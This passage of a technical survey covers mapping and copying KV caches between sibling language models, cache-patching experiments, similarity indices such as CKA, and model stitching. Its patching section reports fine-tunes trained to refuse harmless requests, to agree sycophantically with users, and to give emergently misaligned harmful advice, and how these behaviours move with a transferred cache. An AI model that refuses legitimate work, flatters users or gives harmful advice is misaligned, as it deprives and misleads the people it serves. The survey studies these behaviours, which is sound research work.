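Several of CacheBridge's averages exceed 100%, so the target did better with a mapped cache than with its own. A perfect reconstruction would give exactly 100%.

The clearest example is Qu and colleagues' test of the wide least-squares map from Qwen3 14B to 32B, in which the map failed as a reconstruction. On 64 questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, the target scored 56.25% (36 correct) with its own cache and 79.69% (51 correct) with the mapped one, so at least 15 answers changed. The attention outputs were also far from the target's own, with a squared error about a third of their squared size.

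The higher score may not reflect better knowledge. Heo and colleagues gave Qwen3 32B five worked examples on MMLU, and it scored 82%. On MMLU-Redux, the target had to answer with a single letter and saw no examples, so some of its 28 wrong answers may have been in the wrong format. If so, a disturbance that changed how the model began its answers could raise the score.

On 64 HotpotQA questions with much longer texts, the same map lowered the target's score from 58.37 to 35.37. Retention was 142% on MMLU-Redux and 61% on HotpotQA. The average, 101%, is close to 100% even though the target departed far from its normal behaviour on both benchmarks.

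CacheBridge's overall averages have the same weakness. For Ministral 3 8B to 14B, average retention over all ten tests was 104.90%, but this includes 175% on Qasper. The average over the other nine is about 97%, which is still a good result but doesn't suggest that the mapped cache improves the target in general.

A better source model probably explains the gain for one pair of DeepSeek siblings whose caches were copied unchanged, but it can't explain a gain that Lee and colleagues found when they used Llama 3.2 3B as both source and target. They trained a set of small translators and let the system choose between them for each token. The perfect map in this test was the identity, which would have left the model's average F1 at 0.44. The trained translators raised it to 0.53, although the cosine similarity between the translated and original caches rounded to 1.00.

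*On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* explains that such gains can arise because a trained connection between two models can act as a small fine-tune of the target, even though the target's weights never change. If a model is connected to itself through a trained matrix W, its state h becomes h + Wh, which has the same form as a common fine-tuning method. The paper therefore scores a connection by its accuracy minus that of the best control that receives no useful information from the source.

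To support a claim about shared representations, researchers therefore need to compare the two sets of predictions directly as well as measure retention. They can measure the divergence between the predictions or count how many answers change, as Tao and colleagues did for sibling models.

### Changes that average divergence can miss

Average divergence can be low even when a transfer has seriously failed. Kvedaras and Rasymas transferred a cache from Qwen3.8-27B to the larger Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. In one version they also mapped the running states, and in another they left them empty. The average divergences looked similar, at 0.063 with mapped states and 0.078 with empty ones, but the target recalled a planted access code in 86% of trials in the first version and only 13% in the second.

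Mapped caches can also change the style of the target model's answers. Between Kimi-VL and Kimi-Linear, training the maps for longer left the divergence almost unchanged at about 0.08, but F1 on conversational questions fell from 0.558 after 1,000 steps to 0.462 after 5,000, mostly because the answers got longer. Kvedaras and Rasymas had trained the maps only on chat conversations, so the target model drifted towards chat-style replies even when a short answer was better.

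A mapped cache may carry over the source model's refusal habits. Given a cache from Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen3.5-27B refused to repeat the planted access code in 6 of 100 trials because it judged the code to be sensitive. With its own cache it never refused, while Qwen3.8 refused twice. The average divergence was only 0.016. Kvedaras and Rasymas conclude that the refusals came from the source, but the evidence is thin. When they copied the running states without a fitted correction, Qwen3.5 answered all 100 questions, so the correction itself may have caused some or all of the refusals.

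Repeated mapping makes small errors worse. Kvedaras and Rasymas had Qwen3 8B and 4B take turns answering questions in a conversation. When each switch mapped the whole history again, including parts already mapped, F1 fell to 0.283 by the fifth turn. When each switch mapped only the part the next model had not yet received, average F1 over the five turns was 0.621, close to the 0.650 the models achieved by processing the full text themselves.

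## Patching experiments: what fine-tuning changed and where

Developers fine-tune a model to change its behaviour, so siblings must differ somewhere between reading a prompt and answering it. The difference may already be present in the keys and values that each model stores for the prompt, or it may arise only as the model generates its answer. An R² averages over every token and every entry, so it can't show which. Researchers can test this more directly with patching experiments, in which they replace part of one model's internal state with the other's and check whether the behaviour changes too.

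### Behaviours that move with the cache

In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune three instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 12 tasks each. They then gave each fine-tune's cache to its parent (the same model without the LoRA adapter) and the parent's cache to the fine-tune.

Four of the tasks taught a convention: answering in German, writing without capital letters, refusing harmless requests, or reasoning step by step when the prompt asks for only a number. Another four changed the model's disposition. Three used bad medical advice, risky financial advice or advice about extreme sports to produce emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The fourth taught sycophancy by having the model agree with users' claims about geography, true or false. The last four taught capabilities: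 converting shipping records to JSON in a house style, parsing English sentences into labelled trees, transcribing Georgian words into phonetic symbols, and doing the same for Hungarian words.

Loos and Eberle copied the source's cache into the target for all prompt tokens except the last, for the whole prompt, or for the prompt and the answer. When they included the answer, the target still generated each word with its own weights, but they then copied the source's keys and values for that word into its cache.

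| Behaviour | Parent with the fine-tune's cache | Fine-tune with the parent's cache |
|---|---|---|
| German, refusal | Appears | Mostly disappears |
| No capital letters | Appears, but in only about 48% of answers on Qwen2.5 | Mostly disappears, but only partly on Qwen2.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Appears | Disappears on the Qwen models, persists on Llama |
| Misalignment | Appears, mainly once the last prompt token is included | Mostly disappears |
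| Sycophancy | Appears, most strongly when the answer is included | Declines as more of the cache is copied |
| JSON, sentence parsing | Does not appear | Mostly persists unless the answer is included |
| Phonetic transcription | Appears partly | Mostly persists |

For German on Qwen2.5, copying the fine-tune's cache for all but the last prompt token made the parent answer in German 78 to 97% of the time, depending on the fine-tune's learning rate. Misalignment was rare even in the fine-tunes. Qwen2.5 trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time. Its parent gave none with its own cache, but 4.8% of its answers were misaligned when the fine-tune's cache covered both prompt and answer. For JSON and sentence parsing, the parent's success rate with the fine-tune's prompt cache was 0%, even when the fine-tune was trained at ten times the usual learning rate.

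The parents could already follow any of the four conventions when prompted, and a cache from the fine-tune seems to act like such a prompt. Similarly, a DeepSeek base model began answering retrieval questions when it received its post-trained descendant's cache. Sentence parsing differs because its 117 intents and 77 slot labels appear only in the training data, so the parent has no skill for the cache to activate. Loos and Eberle point out that caches can carry capabilities if researchers train them for that purpose, but their own result is about what ordinary fine-tuning puts in the cache.

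Damage to the cache can't explain most of these changes. In a subset of the tasks, a language-model judge rated answers as about equally coherent with copied and native caches. The main exception was sentence parsing with the parent's cache used throughout, where 17 to 41% of answers ended in repetition.

### A few decisive tokens

Loos and Eberle also extended the copied part of the cache one token at a time and measured whether the target's predictions were closer to the parent's or the fine-tune's. On Qwen2.5, the predictions changed in jumps, many of them at tokens of the system prompt or the chat template (the fixed markers around each message). The user's words mostly made little difference. For the dispositions, the last token of the prompt caused a large jump.

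Qwen3.5 has no system prompt, and its jumps came almost entirely in the last few template tokens. When the copied cache ended with the user's message, the parent's predictions had reached only 0.02 to 0.17 for conventions and dispositions, on a scale from 0 (its original predictions) to 1 (the fine-tune's). The tokens where the jumps occurred are the same in every training example, which may be why fine-tuning attaches a behaviour to them.

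A fine-tune's dependence on its own cache varies with the training. Loos and Eberle fine-tuned Qwen2.5 to answer in German. At their usual learning rate of 0.00001, the model stopped answering in German when given the parent's cache, but it still did so in 64% of answers at 0.0001 and 86% at 0.0002. When they trained all the weights instead of a LoRA adapter, German persisted in about 60% of answers even at 0.00001. At three times that rate, the fine-tune almost always answered in German, but its cache produced German in the parent only 21% of the time. Heavier training had moved most of the behaviour out of the cache. Commercial updates often involve months of post-training, so their behaviours may depend less on the cache than those of a light LoRA fine-tune.

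Copying a base model's cache into its fine-tuned sibling can remove wanted behaviour as well as unwanted behaviour. Loos and Eberle cite Zhao and colleagues, who restored alignment in misaligned fine-tunes by giving them the base model's cache for everything before the user's message. They also cite Lin and colleagues, who gave instruction-tuned models their base models' caches and found that most became more harmful. Values had more influence than keys in that study, so a map that reconstructs keys well but values poorly could lose much of the information that affects this behaviour.

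### The first token on which two models disagree

Behaviour can also depend on how a model's early and late layers work together. Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, studied this by comparing pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions. The two models in each pair continue the same prompt, each choosing its most probable next token, until they choose different tokens. Zhou then measured the tuned model's lead, which is the logit (score before the softmax) of its token minus the logit of the pretrained model's token.

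Zhou then cut both models at about 60% of their depth and ran all four combinations of early and late layers. Let Y(U, L) be the lead when the early layers come from model U and the late layers from model L, with P for pretrained and T for tuned. Replacing the pretrained late layers with the tuned ones changes the lead by

- Y(P, T) − Y(P, P) = 0.76 logits after the pretrained early layers
- Y(T, T) − Y(T, P) = 2.44 logits after the tuned early layers

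These are averages over five pairs of models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. A gain of 0.76 logits multiplies the odds of the tuned model's token against the other by about 2.1, and a gain of 2.44 by about 11.5. The difference between the two gains, 1.68 logits, is the interaction. It was positive for all five pairs, so the tuned late layers had most of their effect only when their input came from the tuned early layers.

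Suppose the tuned late layers add 2f to the lead, where f is a feature in the hidden state. If the pretrained early layers produce f = 0 and the tuned ones produce f = 1, the gain is 0 with the pretrained early layers and 2 with the tuned ones, so the interaction is 2. If both produce f = 1, both gains are 2 and the interaction is 0. A map from the pretrained state to the tuned state would have to add f in the first case but not in the second.

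A mismatch between the two models' coordinates could also have produced the interaction. Zhou tested this by fitting an orthogonal map between their states on half of the prompts. On the other half, the interaction was 1.609 before the correction and 1.615 after. The pretrained state therefore differed from the tuned one by more than a rotation. A general linear map has more freedom and might align the states better, but Zhou didn't test one.

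Fine-tuning doesn't always produce the interaction. OpenMath2 is a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on mathematics. On mathematical prompts, its late layers added 3.43 logits after the pretrained early layers and 3.28 after its own. This resembles the result for the capabilities Loos and Eberle studied, which mostly stayed in the weights. But DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama, a reasoning model from the same base, had an interaction of 1.39 logits on a broad mix of prompts, so the subject of the training alone doesn't determine whether the interaction appears.

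Zhou trained pairs of fine-tunes on identical answers in four formats, requesting each format in ordinary English for one fine-tune and with an invented code such as "DAX" for the other. The codes raised the interaction by 5.56 logits on Qwen3-4B and 4.18 on Llama 3.1 8B. It rose in all six training runs, although it remained negative in two of the three Llama runs with codes. The interaction probably rose because the early layers had to learn what each code meant before the late layers could act on it.

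Zhou exchanged hidden states and let the late layers compute their own keys and values from them, so the experiment did not directly test cached keys and values. Tao and colleagues examined four retrieval questions that DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 answered correctly with its own cache but not with one copied from its predecessor. Restoring its own cache in layers 36 to 42 recovered one answer, while restoring the attention outputs in those layers recovered all four. By layer 36, the copied cache had already altered the hidden state, and correcting the later caches was usually too late to recover the answer.

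### How a map can miss a behaviour or supply it

These experiments suggest that a linear map could change behaviour with little effect on R² by missing a change that affects only a few tokens. Suppose fine-tuning shifts the values at the last token of a 1,000-token prompt by as much as values typically differ from their average. Missing this shift completely would add about a thousandth of the total variance to the map's error, lowering an R² of 0.800 to about 0.799. But in some of Loos and Eberle's models, the last token largely determined whether misalignment appeared. A map could also miss a change within a token that lies in a direction with little variance, as in the earlier two-coordinate example.

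Researchers usually fit and score these maps on web text, which has no chat template. Both the calibration text and the test text therefore lack the decisive tokens, and the R² would be the same whether or not the map handled them correctly. Zhou's invented codes are an extreme case, because the parent has never learned that "DAX" requests JSON, and fitting a map on ordinary text can't add that meaning.

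The other possibility involves the map's offset. Suppose fine-tuning adds the same vector c to every value in a head, so that v_B = v_A + c. The regression then gives W = I and b = c with a perfect R², however large c is. But attention weights sum to 1, so adding c to every value also adds c to the head's output for any query, which could be enough to change the answer's language or tone. Loos and Eberle suggest that LoRA fine-tuning may act "like learned steering written into the prompt representations", and a constant vector is the simplest form of steering.

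A map from the parent to the fine-tune would then add c to a cache that never contained it. If the fine-tune answered in German, the behaviour would have come from the map's offset, not from anything the parent had stored about the prompt. A map in the opposite direction would subtract c and remove the behaviour. Copying has no offset, so R²_copy falls as c grows, but it is still 0.99 if c accounts for 1% of the variance.

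For keys, the constant matters only because of RoPE. The rotation makes the amount that the constant adds to each query-key dot product depend on the distance between the two tokens, so a constant shift can redirect attention towards nearer or more distant tokens. Without rotation, the constant would add the same amount to every dot product for a given query, and the softmax would cancel it.

Real fine-tunes probably fall between these two cases. If only one token in a thousand shifts by c, the best constant for all tokens is about c/1,000, which is far too small to restore the behaviour. The matrix could do better by treating template tokens differently from others, but only if the calibration text includes them. Even web text may reveal part of the change. Loos and Eberle cite evidence that narrow fine-tuning leaves readable traces at the start of unrelated text.

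### A test on the behaviour itself

No published study appears to have run the obvious check, which is to fine-tune a model to behave in a specific way and then measure how often the target shows that behaviour with its own cache, a copied cache and a mapped cache.

*Semantic Cache Distillation* (Ma, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared all three kinds of cache on siblings, with MistralLite, a fine-tune, as the source and Mistral-7B as the target. On CMRC2018, a Chinese reading-comprehension test, the target's F1 was 0.81 with its own cache, 0.27 with the copied one and 0.64 with a linear map that first compressed the keys and values. This gain over copying is much larger than any that Tao and colleagues found for their siblings. Fitting the map on passages from CMRC2018 itself probably helped. Copying would also do especially badly if the two models rotate their keys at different rates, a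 difference the map corrects for. The tests covered question answering and the prediction of ordinary text, but none measured a behaviour that fine-tuning had installed.

Tao and colleagues' comparison covered only retrieval. Loos and Eberle measured installed behaviours but fitted no maps, though they have released their fine-tunes, code and data, so adding a map would take little work. German on Qwen2.5 would be a good first test because copying the parent's prompt cache removes the behaviour completely at the usual learning rate. Applying a faithful map from parent to fine-tune to that cache should restore the behaviour.

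The opposite direction, from the fine-tune to the parent, is a weaker test. A faithful map should stop the parent from answering in German, but a map that merely damaged the cache would do the same.

If copying loses some of the behaviour, the result could be reported as the fraction of that loss the map recovers, much as Shi and colleagues score repairs to reused caches. A score of 0 would mean the map does no better than copying, and 1 would mean it restores the behaviour fully.

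Two more versions of the experiment would help explain the result. Copying with an added constant, already one of the controls for R², would show how much of the recovery comes from the offset. Fitting the map once on web text and once on ordinary conversations in the chat template would show whether it fails only because the data used to fit it lacked the tokens that fine-tuning tied the behaviour to.

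## Similarity indices: how CKA and related scores compare with a fitted map

Many researchers compare two networks by computing a similarity index, a single number for how alike two sets of representations are, instead of fitting a map between them. The most popular index is centered kernel alignment (CKA). Two sibling models can have a perfect CKA score and still be unable to use each other's caches, even though researchers often treat high scores as evidence that two models represent their inputs in the same way.

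Let X and Y hold the source's and target's vectors for the same tokens, one row per token, with the average vector subtracted from each. Linear CKA is

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖²_F / (‖XᵀX‖_F ‖YᵀY‖_F)

where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The formula compares two tables. Each table lists, for every pair of tokens, the dot product of their vectors in one model. CKA is the cosine between the two tables, so it is 1 if they are proportional and 0 if the two models' coordinates are completely uncorrelated.

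In the toy pair of heads with swapped coordinates, the dot product between any two keys is the same in both models, so CKA is exactly 1. Yet copying the first model's cache into the second badly distorted its attention weights.

### What each score ignores

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is another common basis for similarity scores. It finds the linear combination of source coordinates and the linear combination of target coordinates that correlate most strongly with each other. It then finds further pairs in the same way, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The score is usually the average of the squared correlations.

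The Procrustes distance is the smallest value of ‖Y − XQ‖ over all orthogonal maps Q, which are rotations and reflections. If the singular value decomposition of XᵀY is UΣVᵀ, the best map is Q = UVᵀ. If X and Y are scaled to Frobenius norm 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2Ω, where Ω is the sum of the singular values. Ω lies between 0 and 1, and Ω² is the R² of the best orthogonal map that can also rescale X.

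The R² of a fitted map can also serve as a similarity index, and *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) lists it alongside CKA. The table shows which changes do not affect each score.

| Score | Uniform scaling | Rotation or reflection | Any invertible linear change |
|---|---|---|---|
| R² of copying | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| Procrustes distance | Changes | No effect | Changes |
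| Procrustes distance, normalised | No effect | No effect | Changes |
| Linear CKA | No effect | No effect | Changes |
| R² of a least-squares map | No effect | No effect | No effect if made to the source |
| CCA | No effect | No effect | No effect on either side |

All but the first are also unaffected by a constant shift, because they use centered data. The entries for ridge regression are approximate, because the penalty depends slightly on the source's coordinates.

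None of these scores is invariant to exactly the changes that attention can cancel. CKA penalises general linear changes to a head's values, although the output matrix can cancel them. In the toy example where (a, b) became (a, a + b), the best map had an R² of 1, but CKA between the two heads' values was 0.96. For keys, RoPE permits only separate changes to each coordinate pair. CKA can fall when a pair is rescaled, which RoPE permits, but it stays the same under rotations that mix different pairs, which RoPE does not permit.

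### Three cases where the scores disagree

The scores also differ in how much weight they give to each direction, and uncorrelated coordinates make this easy to calculate.

- Stretched: source and target share 100 coordinates with variance 1, but the target multiplies one of them by 10.
- One small coordinate missing: as in the earlier two-coordinate example, the target's variances are 99 and 1. The source has the first coordinate, but its second is unrelated to the target's.
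- One large coordinate shared: both models have a common coordinate with variance 100, and each has another 100 coordinates with variance 1 that are unrelated to the other's.

| Case | R² of the best linear map | CCA | Ω | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stretched | 1 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.20 |
| One small coordinate missing | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.9999 |
| One large coordinate shared | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.99 |

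In the stretched case, ‖YᵀX‖²_F is proportional to 10² + 99 = 199, ‖XᵀX‖_F to 10, and ‖YᵀY‖_F to √(100² + 99), or about 100.5. CKA is therefore 199/1,005, or 0.20, although a linear map recovers the target perfectly. In the third case, CKA is 0.99, but a map recovers only half of the target's variance. So CKA gives no upper or lower limit on R² that holds for every pair of models.

The scores differ because the indices weight directions differently. CCA weights every direction equally, so the match in the third case counts as 1 out of 101. R² weights directions by the target's variance, so the same match counts as 100 out of 200. CKA in effect weights them by squared variance, so it counts as 10,000 out of 10,100. R² can stay high when a small coordinate that a head's queries depend on is lost, and in the second case CKA is about a hundred times less sensitive to that loss.

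*Contravariance Theory* (2026) argues that high linear CKA implies high similarity by Procrustes and ridge regression. This is certain when CKA is exactly 1, because one set of vectors must then be a rotated and rescaled version of the other. But the third case shows that 0.99 isn't high enough to guarantee it when there are a hundred small coordinates. The same paper proves that duplicating features can drive CKA towards zero. For example, a target that stored one coordinate 100 times would have a CKA of 0.20, the same as in the stretched case.

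### Finding corresponding layers

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) introduced CKA to compare neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. They wanted a score that ignores rotation but not stretching, because gradient descent on a linear model learns the same way after its inputs are rotated, but not after they are stretched. They also proved that a score unaffected by every invertible linear change can't distinguish between representations with at least as many independent coordinates as there are examples. They saw CKA's emphasis on directions of high variance as an advantage, since networks trained from different random weights tend to agree on those directions.

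The main test in "Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" used ten small image classifiers with the same architecture but separate random starting weights, so no two were siblings. The task was to match each layer of one network to the layer at the same position in another by picking the most similar layer. Linear CKA was right 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for regression and at most 15.1% for the versions of CCA.

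CKA had no such lead on Transformers. Kornblith and colleagues repeated the test on ten translation models, again with separate starting weights, reading the representations at four points in each sublayer. Linear CKA was right 74 to 96% of the time, regression 37 to 84%, and average squared CCA 88 to 95%. CCA did better than linear CKA at three of the four points. The test checks only whether the correct layer scores highest, so a score can pass it even if its value is not meaningful. A claim about how much two siblings share depends on that value.

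### Changes that CKA misses or exaggerates

In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) tested whether similarity scores respond to changes that affect what a network can do. They deleted principal components from the last layer of BERT, an early Transformer language model, one at a time, starting with the smallest. They then measured how accurately a simple classifier could identify a sentence's sentiment from the remaining components. As a baseline, they used the distance between BERT models trained from different random initial weights.

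The CKA distance exceeded this threshold only after 97% of the components had been removed, when accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63% (guessing gives 50%). The Procrustes distance exceeded it after about 85% had been removed, when accuracy was 70%. PWCCA, a version of CCA that gives more weight to the directions that matter more in one of the representations, exceeded it after about 55%, when accuracy was 75%. But PWCCA was too sensitive in another comparison, where it measured a larger difference between layer 7 in two separately trained BERTs than between layer 7 and any other layer of the same BERT.

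In another test, Ding and colleagues used 100 true siblings, all fine-tuned from one BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Only the random seed of the fine-tuning differed. The siblings performed similarly on ordinary examples, but their accuracy on one set of misleading examples ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. They measured each sibling's distance from the most accurate one and correlated it with the gap in accuracy. The average rank correlation was 0.57 for PWCCA, 0.55 for Procrustes and 0.46 for CKA.

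All three scores correlated somewhat with a behavioural difference between siblings, even though Ding and colleagues computed them on ordinary examples. CKA had the weakest correlation. When both the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds varied, no score had an average correlation above 0.25.

CKA isn't always the weakest, however. In tests on representations from different layers of separately trained BERTs, its correlations of 0.88 and 0.91 were slightly higher than those of Procrustes. It seems to be good at detecting large differences, such as those between layers, but poor at detecting small ones that affect behaviour, and the differences between siblings are mostly small.

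Conversely, Davari and colleagues (2022) showed that CKA can change greatly while the network's function stays the same (recounted in the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, 2023). For example, suppose a model has 100 uncorrelated coordinates of variance 1, and a copy of it has one extra coordinate that no later layer uses. If the extra coordinate is 316 for one token in a thousand and 0 for all others, its variance is about 100. The two models have identical outputs, but the CKA between them is only 0.10.

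The regression is more informative here because its R² depends on the direction of the map. Mapping the altered copy to the original gives an R² of 1, while mapping the original to the copy gives 0.50, which shows that the copy contains something extra. A shared outlier instead raises CKA. Two models with only that one unusual token in common would match the third case in the table, with a CKA of 0.99. Recomputing CKA without the few longest vectors is an easy check for both problems.

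The survey also reports that no similarity measure was consistently best on the ReSi benchmark. This weakens the case for replacing CKA with any single alternative, but it also means a claim about shared structure shouldn't depend on one index.

### Too few tokens and the choice of a zero point

CKA can be high by chance when there are few tokens. If both models produce pure noise with p independent coordinates of equal variance, linear CKA on n tokens is about p/(n + p), which approaches 1 as p grows relative to n. For a head with 128 entries, that is 0.50 on 128 tokens but 0.001 on the 128,000 tokens that Heo and colleagues used for their maps. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) recommends a debiased version of CKA to address this problem.

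CKA estimates can also be too low. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) found that a popular estimator can give arbitrarily low scores to perfectly aligned representations when it uses only a sample of both the inputs and the neurons, and it offers a corrected estimator. This matters most in brain research, where experiments record only some of the neurons, whereas anyone with a model's weights can read every coordinate.

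*Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) proves that neither CKA nor the squared Procrustes distance has an estimator that is unbiased across a range of true values, and proposes a replacement measure. Debiased CKA is still useful because, as *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows, it averages zero on randomly paired data.

Another approach is to measure the score that chance alone would produce. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) repeatedly shuffles one model's examples so that they no longer match the other's, recomputes the similarity each time, and uses a high quantile of the results as a threshold. Scores below the threshold become 0, and a perfect score stays at 1. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) applies this to the best score over all pairs of layers. It finds the best pair again after every shuffle, because picking the highest of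 many scores inflates the result.

These papers are part of a dispute over the Platonic representation hypothesis, the idea that different models converge on similar representations as they improve. After calibration, CKA no longer rose with model size. *From Plato to Aristotle* replies that the calibration itself may have removed the rise. When two models are compared by their highest score across pairs of layers, the threshold tends to be set by the pair of layers with the highest chance level. Subtracting it can therefore change which of two pairs of models ranks as more similar. Debiased CKA avoids this because its chance level is zero for every pair of layers.

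For siblings with the same width and plenty of text, chance similarity is a minor concern. Shuffling only among occurrences of the same word, as in the mismatched-token control for regression, would give CKA a more useful baseline.

### Adjacent layers of one model

Two studies of cache compression found that CKA can be high when a direct comparison shows low similarity. *xKV* (2025) compared the caches of different layers within a single model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The cosine similarity between a token's value vectors in adjacent layers was low, but CKA between many pairs of layers was very high. *VFold* (2026) found the same for keys and values on mathematics problems, and concluded that adjacent layers are similar only up to a change of basis.

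*xKV* shows algebraically that CKA is high only if the main patterns of variation across tokens are the same in both layers. The cosine can still be low, because the layers may record these patterns along different coordinates. *xKV* therefore stores one set of patterns for four neighbouring layers and a separate matrix for each layer that converts them into that layer's cache.

*xKV* worked far better than methods that assume the vectors themselves are similar. On LongBench, a collection of tasks with long texts, the model averaged 43.2 with its full cache and 42.3 with *xKV* at about an eighth of the size. With MiniCache, which directly merges the vectors of adjacent layers, it averaged 30.6, even though the cache shrank by a factor of only 1.3. In this case CKA was a better guide than cosine similarity to what a linear method could exploit. But *xKV* computes new matrices for every prompt,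 so these results don't show that a single fixed matrix would convert one layer's cache into another's.

Cosine similarity is as informative as CKA for deciding whether to copy a cache from one sibling model to another. If CKA is high but cosine similarity is low, the cache would probably need a fitted map, whereas copying might be enough if both are high.

### Scale, shape and the output matrix

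A similarity score is easier to interpret when its connection to the model's performance is known. Lin and Sun (2026) derived such a connection in *PRISM*, a method for comparing a base model with its variants. They applied it to LoRA fine-tunes, which are siblings of their base, and to quantized copies, which store the same weights at lower precision. *PRISM* uses the final hidden states rather than the keys and values. The output matrix converts these states into scores for the next token.

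Let ρ_T and ρ_P be the root-mean-square lengths of the base's and the variant's hidden states. For any orthogonal map W, the average squared difference between the base's states and the variant's mapped states is exactly

(ρ_T − ρ_P)² + 2ρ_Tρ_P(1 − Ω_W)

where Ω_W is the uncentered cosine similarity between the two sets of states after the mapping. The first term measures the change in scale and the second the change in shape. If the lengths are 10 and 9 and Ω_W is 0.95, the scale term is 1 and the shape term is 9.

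The model's average loss can't change by more than a constant times the square root of this sum, plus a third term for differences between the two output matrices. The constant is the largest distance between the output vectors of any two tokens. Lin and Sun allow only orthogonal maps because a general linear map would correct the changes of scale and shape that they want to measure.

By default, W is the identity, which amounts to copying the states unchanged. This gives one of the few published comparisons of siblings in their original coordinates. After 300 steps of LoRA training on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Llama 3.1 8B had an Ω_W of 0.94 with its base on MMLU and 0.76 on TriviaQA, a trivia test. Its hidden states kept almost the same length, so the squared difference was about 2(1 − Ω_W) times their squared length, or 11% on MMLU and 48% on TriviaQA.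 Even a light fine-tune can therefore change the final states a lot on some texts. But the final states have passed through every layer, so they may change more than most of the cache does.

The limit on the loss is very loose. For one 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B, the limit was 98 on MMLU, while the loss had changed by only 0.036. The limit is more useful for ranking variants by how much they have degraded. For quantized copies, its rank correlation with the actual change in loss averaged 0.88 across two models and five tests. CKA did about as well, at 0.90, so despite its faults it can rank versions of one model that range from slightly to badly damaged.

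Separate terms give more guidance than a single score. Quantizing the output matrix raised the third term, while low-bit quantization of the other weights mainly changed the shape. Lin and Sun added the shape term as a penalty to the training objective of the TruthfulQA fine-tune. This reduced the average change in loss on the five other tests from 0.84 to 0.68, which suggests that the drift in shape contributed to the damage. The penalty made little difference to fine-tunes that had drifted less.

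### When to use an index and when to fit a map

An index is most useful for a first survey, such as finding which layers of two models correspond or which of 50 fine-tunes has moved furthest from its base. It needs no separate text for fitting and can work with little data. When Lin and Sun cut their test set from 512 passages to eight, CKA still ranked the quantized versions of Llama 3.1 8B with a correlation of 0.90. Using an index instead of regression saves little computation, though, because regression starts from the same products, XᵀX and XᵀY.

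Converting a cache requires a fitted map, which is also better than a similarity index for measuring how much one model's state reveals about another's. The map predicts one model's state from the other's, researchers can test it on new text, and its score is the share of variance it explains. According to *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025), CKA's numerical values have no such intuitive meaning. The paper also found that a version of CKA could differ considerably from the similarity measured by model stitching, which joins parts of two networks and runs the result.

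Researchers can compare siblings more precisely than any one score allows by measuring R² on new text for three maps: copying the activations unchanged, the best orthogonal map with scaling, and the best general linear map. In the stretched case above, the scores would be 0.59, 0.60 and 1. Rotation adds almost nothing and the general map adds a great deal, which correctly identifies the difference as a stretch. A large gain from rotation would mean that fine-tuning had rotated the coordinates, which CKA cannot detect.

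## Stitching experiments: joining siblings and separately trained models

Model stitching joins the lower layers of one network to the upper layers of another and measures how well the hybrid performs. If it performs about as well as the second network alone, the second network's upper layers can evidently use the output of the first network's lower layers. Researchers have stitched many pairs of networks that share no weights, and the results help separate similarities that come from siblings' shared base from those found between any two well-trained networks.

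### How stitching works

A stitching experiment has five steps:

1. Freeze two trained networks, the source and the target, and choose a layer in each.
2. Run an input through the source up to its chosen layer and take the hidden state.
3. Apply a simple map to that state, usually a linear one. This map is the stitch.
4. Pass the result to the target's next layer and run the rest of the target.
5. Fit the stitch on training inputs, then compare the hybrid with the unmodified target on new inputs.

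The difference in step 5 is the stitching penalty. If the target misclassifies 5% of images on its own and the hybrid misclassifies 7%, the penalty is 2 percentage points.

Lenc and Vedaldi introduced the method in 2015 for image classifiers. They found that some early layers of a network trained on photographs of places were compatible with AlexNet, another image classifier. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, made stitching a general way to compare networks. They trained pairs of image classifiers from different random starting weights and could stitch each pair at every layer with at most about 3 points of extra error. The extra error was high when the source was an untrained network, especially at the upper layers, so the stitch alone could not explain the good results with trained networks.

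Bansal and colleagues argue that stitching has advantages over CKA. They compared a classifier trained on labelled images with one that had learned its features without labels. CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer, but the stitching penalty never exceeded 3 points. A stitch can discard the unused coordinates that lower CKA. Stitching is also directional. Lower layers trained on 25,000 images improved a network trained on 10,000, which no symmetric index could show.

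One of their experiments comes close to a sibling test. They saved a network after 40, 80 and 160 passes through its training data and stitched the lower layers of each version into the 80-pass version. The later version's layers improved it, so the features remained compatible as training continued. Because they trained the stitch, the result doesn't show whether the saved versions also shared coordinates.

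### Fitting to the activations or to the task

In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues compared two ways of fitting the stitch. Direct matching uses least squares to predict the target's activations from the source's, much as the ridge regressions for caches do. Task loss matching runs the hybrid, compares its output with the target's normal output, and adjusts the stitch by gradient descent. The paired networks had the same architecture but different random starting weights, so they were not siblings.

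On ResNet-20, an image classifier, stitches trained on the task came close to the target's own accuracy. Even the worst one, placed after the first layer, reached 80% of that accuracy. Stitches fitted by least squares did clearly worse and failed at several layers, although they worked fairly well in the middle of ResNet-20 and at almost every layer of a smaller network.

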